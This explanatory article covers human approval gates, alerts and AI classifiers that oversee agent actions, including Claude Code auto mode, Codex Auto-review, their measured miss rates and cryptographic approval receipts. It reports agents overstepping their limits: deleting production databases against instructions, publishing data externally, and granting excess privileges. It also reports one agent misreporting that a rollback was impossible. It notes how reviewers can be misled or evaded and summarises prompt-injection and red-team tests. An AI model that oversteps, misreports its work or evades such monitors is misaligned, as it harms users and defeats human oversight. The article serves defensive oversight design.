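# Human approval and escalation for high-stakes AI agent actions

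## How a person comes to decide on an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is finished or it needs a person. A tool call is each action the agent asks a piece of software to perform, such as running a command or sending a payment.

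Most tool calls are harmless, but a few do lasting damage if they are wrong, so organisations that use agents try to have people decide on those few. They can make the agent wait until someone approves the action, or let it work while software monitors it and bring people together quickly when something looks bad. Either way, the first person to see the problem may have to escalate it, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority, knowledge or time.

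### An agent about to delete customer records

In an invented example, an online shop tells an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for three years. The accounts are in the production database, the live one that the shop runs on. Staff expect the agent to delete about 4,000 accounts. The agent finds a column with the date of each customer's last login and decides to delete every account whose date is more than three years old or missing. But the date is also missing for 56,000 customers who order by telephone and never log in. The command would therefore delete 60,000 accounts, many of them belonging to people who bought something last month.

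A person can step in at four points, and the mistake looks different at each.

The earliest thing a person can review is the plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which the user sees the intended steps and can edit or approve them before anything happens. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also favours this for complicated work, and its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. Someone at the shop who knows about the telephone customers could strike out "or missing" at this stage, without putting any data at risk. But the plan might read only "remove inactive accounts" and leave the treatment of missing dates to the command that the agent writes later. Even so, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will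 do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

Next, a person can review a single action after the agent has written the exact command but before it runs. The approver can see the command itself, but a one-line deletion command looks much the same whether it removes 4,000 rows or 60,000. Showing the row count beside it would reveal the error. The approver can also have more options than yes or no. In LangChain's agent-building software, a reviewer can approve a tool call, change it before it runs, or reject it with feedback.

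Suppose the agent needs no approval and deletes the rows in batches, at 1,000 a minute. A monitor, software (often another AI model) that examines an agent's activity, flags the unusual volume and sends an alert. Twenty minutes after the first deletion, an engineer cuts off the agent's access to the database. By then the agent has deleted 20,000 of the 60,000 rows.

The last opportunity is review after the fact, when someone reads the log the next morning or a telephone customer complains. The shop can restore the rows if it has a backup and correct the rule before the next run, but it cannot recover the orders it lost overnight.

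### Gates and alerts

The approvals in this example are approval gates, which prevent an action from running until a person agrees to it. In coding tools, a gate usually appears as a permission prompt. An alert is a notice that something may be wrong, and the action keeps running unless someone intervenes.

A gate is ordinary software placed between the agent and the tool. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, a run that reaches a gated tool call records an interruption instead of executing the call. It then returns the pending request with a saved copy of its state. The surrounding application collects the approval or rejection, and the same run resumes where it stopped.

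Telling an agent to ask first is a much weaker safeguard, because only the agent's compliance holds the action back. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. IMDA therefore advises organisations to prefer fixed tool-level rules over prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions. Even a real approval gate covers only the routes on which somebody has placed it. In 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS using an access token that, Techzine reported, was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions.

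Gates delay every request, including the harmless ones. If the shop's agent stops fifty times a day and each answer takes six minutes, the agent is idle for five hours. People then have a reason to answer faster or to remove the gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each action as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows.

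Alerts cost nothing while all is well. Their price is whatever damage happens before someone stops the agent, which in the shop's case is simple to work out:

rows lost = rows deleted per minute × minutes until the agent stops

Those minutes include the time it takes for the monitor to detect a problem, the message to reach someone, that person to understand it and decide, and the stop to take effect. If the harm is complete before then, the alert comes too late to prevent it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and included all the backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An on-call engineer can't respond that quickly. An alert therefore suits harm that builds up slowly or that someone can reverse, and a gate suits harm that is sudden and permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes roughly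 the same distinction, allowing the agent to modify a file and notify the user, who can undo the change, but requiring it to wait before it deletes data or sends money.

The two designs also differ when nobody responds, because a gated action does not happen and an alerted one does. Designers can blur this difference by adding a time limit to the gate, after which the software acts on its own. If it lets the action proceed, the gate is really an alert with a delay. IMDA advises denying the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

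### In the loop, on the loop, and when

Writers on AI policy usually describe a person's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its result by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind. They point out that an older scale of automation puts "executes if the human approves" and "allows the human a restricted time to veto" on neighbouring rungs, as if the second were only slightly more automated than the first.

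The labels attach to a particular decision, so the same employee can hold both positions during one task.

| Where the person steps in | Rows already lost | If nobody responds | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | None | The agent does not start | In the loop for the plan, on the loop while it runs |
| Approving the action | None | The command does not run | In the loop |
| Answering an alert | 1,000 for each minute of delay | The deletion runs to the end | On the loop |
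| Reviewing afterwards | All 60,000 | The error stands and may recur | On the loop, for future runs only |

Decisions can be synchronous or asynchronous. People make a synchronous decision in real time, as when a developer is at the keyboard when the prompt appears, or several engineers on a call decide whether to shut an agent down. In an asynchronous decision, the request goes into a queue and the approver gets to it later. Software can support very long waits by storing the agent's state in a database; LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation describes pauses of minutes, hours or even days. The approver has time to investigate and consult a colleague, but the task stalls and circumstances may change before it resumes. For example, a deletion command that matched 4,000 rows on Friday evening may match more on Monday.

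Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" more narrowly, for review that comes after a decision has taken effect and can only shape later ones. They class a slow approval that still arrives before the effect as synchronous with latency. Their usage emphasizes whether the person can still prevent anything, while the everyday usage, which engineers building approval queues tend to have in mind, concerns whether the person has to be there at the time. Both are useful, so readers have to check which one a writer means.

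Some actions happen too fast for a person to stop and too often for a person to approve. Baum and Laux use the term anticipatory control for cases like a car's emergency braking, where a human can set the sensitivity in advance but cannot step in when the car brakes. In the shop, a person might decide, well before the agent proposes anything, that a database account cannot delete more than 5,000 rows in a day.

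### Two explanations of a careless approval

Even if the shop had installed a gate that showed the full command, an employee might have clicked "approve" within two seconds. Such a quick approval has two common explanations, each with a different remedy.

The first is alert fatigue. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes it as busy workers becoming desensitised to safety alerts and so ignoring them or failing to respond properly. Writers on AI agents often call it "approval fatigue" when it affects approval requests. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), defines it as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. An employee with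 alert fatigue has stopped reading the requests, while one with automation bias may read the command, assume that the agent had a good reason for including the missing dates, and agree. Cutting the number of requests should reduce fatigue, but it would do little for an approver who trusts the agent too much and would probably approve even the first request of the day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the two as separate mechanisms. In practice they are hard to distinguish, since a long run of harmless requests both reduces attention and builds trust, and either could explain why an approver gets worse over an afternoon.

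### Older practices, and the question for the evidence

None of these designs started with AI. Sign-off by several people borrows from two-person rules, which stop anyone from launching a weapon or releasing a large payment alone. The urgent call that gathers everyone under one leader borrows from incident command, which emergency services and software operations teams use. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, the debate over autonomous weapons, and machine learning. In aviation, the operator is there to prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, a person must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, developers use people's responses to train the model further. An employee who supervises an agent has to both prevent harm and authorise actions, usually while doing other work.

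The older practices cannot settle whether the person's decision has any effect. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without real judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, and say that effective oversight depends on knowledge of the system, the power to change what it does, enough sustained attention to notice and respond to a problem, and a reason to take the job seriously. IMDA uses a less strict definition and counts approval checkpoints as part of human oversight. The practical concern is the same under either definition. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the company's policy states.

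An approval step that is only a formality can still do harm, because the shop that trusts it may postpone the row limit and neglect the backups. The shop will also have a record naming the employee who approved the action. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes that employee's position using the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

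Approval rates alone cannot show when a human decision changes the outcome and when it only records consent. An approver who says yes almost every time may not be paying attention, or may be reviewing an agent that is almost always right. The informative cases are those in which the proposal was bad and the person had the chance to stop it, and these are rare in a well-run system. Researchers can create them by slipping a wrong proposal in among the real ones and blocking it before it takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests. Similarly, in the controlled study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts.

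## Choosing which actions need a person

Approval gates slow agents down and tire reviewers, so organisations have to choose where to put them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends pausing an agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome. Nobody knows beforehand exactly which actions those are, so organisations go by features of an action that they can check before it runs.

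### What makes an action worth stopping

Whether an action can be undone matters most, because it determines whether a later check can still help. This depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. Deleting a file is serious if it was the only copy, but minor if version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) has another.

A routine command can become dangerous at scale. Engineers often stop stuck processes, but Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to do so across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

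Effects outside the agent's own environment are hard to undo because someone else may already have the data. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Taking the page down later would not have removed any copies other people had made.

Money is the easiest criterion to turn into a rule, since the amount is a number in the request. The rule also needs a running total, or an agent could make ten £900 payments under a £1,000 limit without anyone noticing.

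An action that widens an account's privileges, meaning what it has permission to do, may cause no harm at the time, but it removes a limit on everything the agent does next. In a third case from Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Switching off logs or monitoring belongs in this category too.

Uncertainty can be about what the action will do, as with the shop's missing login dates, or about whether the user asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. IMDA's framework also treats behaviour that is unusual for the agent as a reason to involve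 a person, alongside high stakes, irreversibility and boundaries that users set for themselves.

Whether an action needs human review depends on all the criteria together. A small, permanent deletion that the user requested by name may not need it, while a large one that the agent inferred from a vague instruction probably does.

### Tiers, and who assigns them

Most organisations turn these criteria into a few tiers, each with its own approval requirement. Here is the baseline in the AWS guidance, with invented examples from the shop:

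| Kind of action | Approval | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | None | Counting inactive accounts |
| Low-risk change | One reviewer | Correcting a product description |
| Money, deletion or messages to outsiders | Stricter: one reviewer, several, or approval out of band | Deleting customer accounts |

Out-of-band approval uses a separate channel, such as a phone call or another app, so that someone who has taken over the first channel can't also approve the action.

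The type of action and the resource it affects determine the starting tier. AWS recommends also considering how often the agent has made similar requests, the time of day, where the request came from, and any recent anomalies. A refund might normally need one approver, but the fortieth refund in an hour could need two. AWS also advises organisations to check periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust the thresholds.

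A language model could assign the tier, and it would interpret unusual requests better than a list of rules. But AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because a model may read the same untrusted material as the agent. Suppose the shop's agent is processing customer emails, and one describes a bulk deletion as routine maintenance. A model that reads the email might therefore put the deletion in a lower tier. A rule that sends every deletion of more than 1,000 rows to two approvers applies whatever the email contains. AWS allows a model's assessment as an optional input, provided that a fixed layer checks it again. One cautious approach is to let the model raise an action's tier but never lower it.

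Fixed rules work best when requests have a fixed form. A payment tool has a field for the amount, which software can compare with a limit. A coding agent mostly writes free-form commands, and a command that runs a script shows little of what the script will do. Allowing every script would make the rules useless as a safeguard, but stopping every script would again send people too many prompts. Fixed rules also can't settle whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers the shared server. These limits are the main reason coding tools now use models as reviewers, despite the risk that concerns AWS.

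The big agent platforms have independently chosen to require human review for only some actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. AWS's Bedrock Agents service offers developers a yes-or-no confirmation and a "return of control" that passes the whole function call back to the application, where a person can change it. LangChain lets developers set a policy for each tool.

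The platforms differ more on how approval requirements should change. One popular idea, graduated autonomy, is to loosen the requirements as an agent builds a good record. That is reasonable for frequent actions, but a thousand successful file edits are weak evidence about how the agent will handle its first database migration.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a model that labels each proposed action as allowed or blocked. When it launched as a research preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer choice for developers who were switching off permission checks, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic later made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same default for most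 Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers were to get notice before the change reached them.

Claude Code checks each tool call against fixed rules before sending it to the classifier. It allows built-in tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, and any specific commands the user has allowed in the settings. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and easily undo them through version control. The AWS baseline is stricter and requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes.

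Claude Code suspends the user's broadest allow rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the commands most able to do damage bypass the classifier. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send data.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, file operations outside the project and calls to external services. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the output of tools, because hostile instructions tend to enter there. Removing this material leaves the classifier with less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot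 determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Classification has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then looks for an exception, then considers what the user authorised. The rules cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By default the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but administrators can add their company's own services.

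The classifier applies a strict standard for authorisation. A user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given an instruction. The classifier also has to assess what a command does as well as how it is worded, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents.

Anthropic's auto mode blocks some actions even if the user consents to them. These "hard denies" include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. A hard deny is stricter than an ordinary block rule, but it still depends on the classifier recognising the action.

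A block does not normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the restriction, and it may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead because there is nobody to ask.

This limit can catch an agent that repeatedly attempts harmful actions, but not reliably. Suppose an agent makes three harmful attempts and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, the miss rate in Anthropic's own tests. The chance of blocking all three is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 57%, so at least one would get through 43% of the time. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the misses are independent and that the agent does not switch to something safer. Even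 so, counting blocks can't make up for a classifier that misses many harmful actions.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positives, which are alerts or blocks raised against something harmless, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

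The 17% figure matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode, but it is also the least precise. It represents about nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the classifier's instructions either failed to fix the problem or had unacceptable drawbacks. The person who wrote the request would know what they meant by it, so they could plausibly catch this kind of error if they read the approval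 prompt.

Auto mode has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it for two weeks with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks. A separate set that Apollo kept back is better evidence of general improvement. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

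Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Nor does the difference between this 7% and the earlier 17% show that misses have more than halved. The 17% came from well-meaning agents that overstepped, a different problem that may be harder for the classifier.

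Whether these rates are good enough depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers it a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. Few people may review that carefully, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did in Anthropic's later study. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

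### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature, but its boundary is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network connections the agent can use. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. To act outside it, the agent has to request approval, and Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox.

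*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720. The proportions vary with the task and the user's sandbox setup.

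The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. This result can't be ranked against auto mode's 83% on real cases because the test sets differ too much. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They don't regard Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

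Auto-review's reviewer and auto mode's classifier work from different evidence. The reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job name came from, which the classifier cannot. But it also reads the same untrusted content as the agent, which AWS warns about. The sandbox partly addresses this because fixed software decides which actions need review, though a model still decides the requests that reach the reviewer.

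Auto-review also stops the agent sooner, ending its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. According to OpenAI, a user can then override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, compared how well the two products resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer, so Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode had little left to prevent, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded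 against the Claude models without it. The test therefore shows more about the underlying models than about the two reviewers, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

The companies also differ in their defaults. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions"), a guide to ChatGPT's desktop app and Codex, still recommends asking the user for approval at the sandbox boundary as the starting point for most tasks. Desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. The policy is stricter inside OpenAI, where Auto-review is mandatory for staff who use Codex and now blocks attempts to disable monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

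### Why an accurate monitor still raises mostly false alerts

Harmful actions are rare, which limits how useful any monitor's alerts can be. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Someone who investigates all 109 alerts will find 9 real problems, so the monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is about 8%. In general:

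precision = (catch rate × harmful actions) ÷ (catch rate × harmful actions + false-positive rate × harmless actions)

Harmless actions are so numerous that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alerts than real ones. Catching every harmful action would add only one real alert and leave precision, the share of alerts that are real, at about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to nearly 50%.

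Better monitors can improve both rates, but with a given monitor the designer mostly trades one for the other by changing the threshold, the amount of suspicion needed to raise an alert. The first two rows below are invented. The last two apply Anthropic's error rates for auto mode to the same imaginary 10,000 actions, using the rates for real overeager actions.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alerts | Precision |
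|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The stricter threshold removes 90 false alerts and misses two more harmful actions. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the organisation saves seven and a half hours of work. The stricter threshold would be a bad choice if either of the two actions could delete a customer database, but a reasonable one if the worst outcome were a broken test. The comparison also assumes that people investigate the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. If they don't, the looser threshold may catch fewer harmful actions than expected.

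Auto mode's second stage makes a similar trade, removing about 800 of the 849 false alerts but letting through roughly one harmful action in ten. Low precision is also less of a burden when the alert goes to the agent, because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block. But false blocks add up over a long session. With a 0.4% false-positive rate, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions checked by the classifier has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. Some of those denials may have been false positives, and the 10% figure doesn't show how many.

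Organisations can also improve precision by giving the monitor fewer harmless actions to examine. If a sandbox contained 9,280 of the 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's illustration, and all 10 harmful ones were among the other 720, the original monitor would raise 9 real alerts and about 7 false ones, and its precision would rise from 8% to 56%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless actions that cross the sandbox boundary look more suspicious than the average harmless action. OpenAI similarly advises that if too many routine actions need review, users should adjust the boundary before they teach the reviewer to approve them.

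The boundary then has to be in the right place. If three of the ten harmful actions happened inside the sandbox, the monitor would never examine them. Its precision would still be about 47%, and the alerts would not reveal the three it had missed.

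## What the approver sees and what the approval covers

Approvers often have not followed the agent's work, so they can judge an action only by what the request shows. A usable request gives the exact action, its target, its expected effect, whether it can be undone, the evidence behind it, and the time left to decide.

### Two requests for the same payment

Suppose the online shop also has an agent that pays suppliers. A packaging company has sent an invoice for £48,200, and two days ago an email in the company's name gave new bank details. The email could be genuine, but fraudsters send emails like this to divert payments to themselves. The agent has updated the supplier's record and now wants to pay. A poor request might read:

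> The finance agent wants to use send_payment to settle Harlow Packaging's outstanding invoice. Approve or deny?

Every word is true, and someone who knows that the shop owes the money would probably agree. Here is a good request for the same payment:

| Field | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Send £48,200.00 by same-day transfer from the shop's main account |
| Target | Harlow Packaging, account ending 4417. This is the first payment to this account; earlier ones went to an account ending 9052 |
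| Expected effect | Settles invoice 2093 in full and leaves £61,300 in the main account |
| Can it be undone? | Not reliably. The shop's bank can ask for the money back, but may not get it |
| Evidence | The invoice matches the purchase order. The new bank details came by email, and nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm them |
| Time left | Answer by 15:00 today. Without an answer, the agent will not pay. The invoice is due on Friday |

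The approver can now see that the account is new and unchecked, and has time to phone the supplier.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a similar list: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and a history of what the agent has done so far. The reasoning needs care because it could persuade a person to approve, just as it could sway auto mode's classifier. The agent may also make an honest mistake. According to *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, the agent in the Replit deletion told its user that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. Software should therefore fill in as many fields as it can from the payment system's records, and label anything the agent wrote as the agent's claim.

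Default prompts tend to contain much less. LangChain's standard request consists of a notice that the tool needs approval, followed by the tool's name and inputs. In the documentation's example, the reviewer can read the exact command for deleting old orders, but the number of rows deleted appears only in the result, after the deletion. Developers can replace the standard text with the output of a function, which could count the rows first.

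### Tying an approval to one action

A good approval request is of little use if the agent can change the payment after someone approves it. UT Austin's lecture gives the example of a person who approves the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent works out the students, grades and recipients while it is already making changes, so the person has approved the goal without seeing those details. It is safer for the agent to prepare the complete action first and for the person to approve exactly that action.

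Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes one way to enforce this. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one author's proposal and not an adopted standard. In August 2026, the IETF's page for Schrock's draft listed it as an individual submission with no area director, the official responsible for steering a document towards publication. The underlying techniques are much older. Applied to the shop's payment, they work like this:

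1. Software writes the payment as a record with the amount, currency, destination account and other details. It puts the record into a fixed form, with the fields in a set order and no optional spacing, so that the same payment always produces the same text.
2. It hashes the text, which means reducing it to a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the account number produces a completely different fingerprint. The draft uses SHA-256, a standard hash function designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint.
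3. It puts this fingerprint into a second record, together with the approver's identity, the version of the approval policy, the system that will make the payment, a one-time number and an expiry time. Then it hashes the second record.
4. The approver's device displays the payment, and the approver signs the second fingerprint. The device creates this digital signature with a private key that it keeps to itself, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.
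5. Just before sending the money, the payment system recomputes both fingerprints using the payment it is about to make. It continues only if they match, the signature is valid, and nobody has used or cancelled the approval.

In short:

action hash = SHA-256(payment in fixed form)

signed hash = SHA-256(action hash, approver, policy version, payment system, one-time number, expiry)

If the agent changes the account number after the approval, the action hash changes, and so does the signed hash. The signature then no longer matches, and the payment system rejects the payment.

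That refusal depends on where the check happens. Schrock considers the check strongest inside the system that carries out the action. Software between the agent and the payment system can also do it, which protects well against a mistaken or hijacked agent, but anyone who controls that software's code can bypass the check. In the weakest arrangement, the agent acts regardless of the signatures, which serve only as records.

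A hash also protects only what is in the record. The shop's command to delete inactive accounts keeps the same hash even if it later matches thousands more customers. The UT Austin lecture recommends adding the conditions that the reviewer relied on to the record and checking them again immediately before acting. In its example, an agent requests approval to publish a make-up quiz. The approved record contains the student's ID, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and the conditions that nobody has published or attempted the quiz. If any of this has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request. The shop could get similar protection by having someone approve a list of 4,000 account numbers instead of the command that finds them.

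### One-time numbers, expiry and revocation

Without a one-time number, the agent could use one approval to pay the supplier twice. This could happen by accident if the connection drops after the first payment and the agent tries again. The second payment is identical to the first, so its hash matches and the signature is still valid. A one-time number prevents this because the payment system records it as used and rejects it if it is used again. The system must check and record the number in a single step, or two copies of the request that arrive together could both pass. Schrock notes that two payment systems with separate records of used numbers could still each accept the same approval.

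Without an expiry time, an approval from March could release money in June, when the supplier may have closed the account or the shop may have paid another way. Schrock and UT Austin both use a 15-minute expiry in their examples. In Schrock's, the system requests approval for a $2.4 million transfer, an approver signs after three and a half minutes, and the system completes the process 22 seconds later. The 15 minutes cover both the decision and the execution, so someone who signs in the last minute leaves the payment system very little time. Where approvers take hours to respond, a better design would set a long deadline for the decision and a short one for using the approval.

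Revocation means cancelling an approval, or the key behind it, before it expires. Suppose the approver agrees to the payment, then phones the supplier and learns that the email was fake. Without revocation, the approval remains usable until it expires. Similarly, someone who steals the approver's device and learns the PIN can use the key until it expires. Revocation doesn't change the signature, so the payment system has to check the current list of revocations before it pays. Schrock points out that if an organisation revokes a key an hour after a payment, the signature still passes an offline check. If the list is unavailable, the draft treats the result as undetermined, which does not count as permission. Revocation can't recover money that has already left the account.

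### What a signature or a tap on a phone proves

Schrock considers the gravest risk to be that an approver signs one action believing it is another. A faulty or malicious app could display a £48 payment and ask for a signature on one for £48,200. The signature would still verify, because it and the hash would both belong to the larger payment. The draft therefore requires the app to build its display from the same data that it hashes. For the most valuable payments, it also requires a second display, from a different provider, showing the amount and recipient. It suggests running drills, with the approvers' prior consent, in which the display deliberately differs from the action, to measure whether they read what they sign.

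Out-of-band approval on a separate device helps in a similar way. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is an existing standard for this, written with call centres, bank branches and payment terminals in mind. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* applies it to agents.

The application running the agent sends a request to an identity provider, the service that manages users' logins, and names the person who must approve. The provider replies with a temporary request ID, which lasts two minutes in the standard's example, and contacts the person's phone. The person logs in there and approves or refuses. If they approve, the application exchanges the ID for an access token, a digital pass that it presents to the payment service. The application can exchange each ID only once.

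CIBA alone does not tie the approval to a particular payment. A request can include a short message for both devices to display, but it is meant to show the user that the devices are part of the same transaction, and the standard's example is "W4SCT". The access token may also cover a whole category of actions. Auth0's sample code requests permission for trading in general, so the same token could allow a different trade unless the trading service checks more than that permission. Schrock suggests using CIBA to reach the approver and recording the answer with a signature on the exact action.

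CIBA can also let a stranger who knows someone's username fill that person's phone with requests. An optional secret code, which the user must enter before a request can start, prevents this. But the standard forbids applications from storing the code, so an agent running overnight would have nobody to ask for it. Fernandez and colleagues exempt some applications, including those that have already established who the user is.

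Naveen Kaul of IBM and the key manufacturer Yubico describe a system that sends an agent's high-risk request through CIBA and has the approver accept it by tapping a hardware key, a small physical device. They present the tap as proof that a specific, verified person was there and authorised the action. A tap alone shows only that somebody had the key. Connecting it to the key's owner also requires a PIN or fingerprint, and the organisation must have registered the key to the right person. Even then, the tap doesn't prove that the person understood what they agreed to. The request in Kaul's example reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", which would not tell the approver if Vendor X's bank details had changed two days earlier.

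### Reject, amend or take over

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends yes-or-no confirmation in Amazon Bedrock Agents as a defence against instructions hidden in data the agent reads. The service's other option, return of control, lets the person edit the proposed action, which the surrounding application then carries out instead of the agent.

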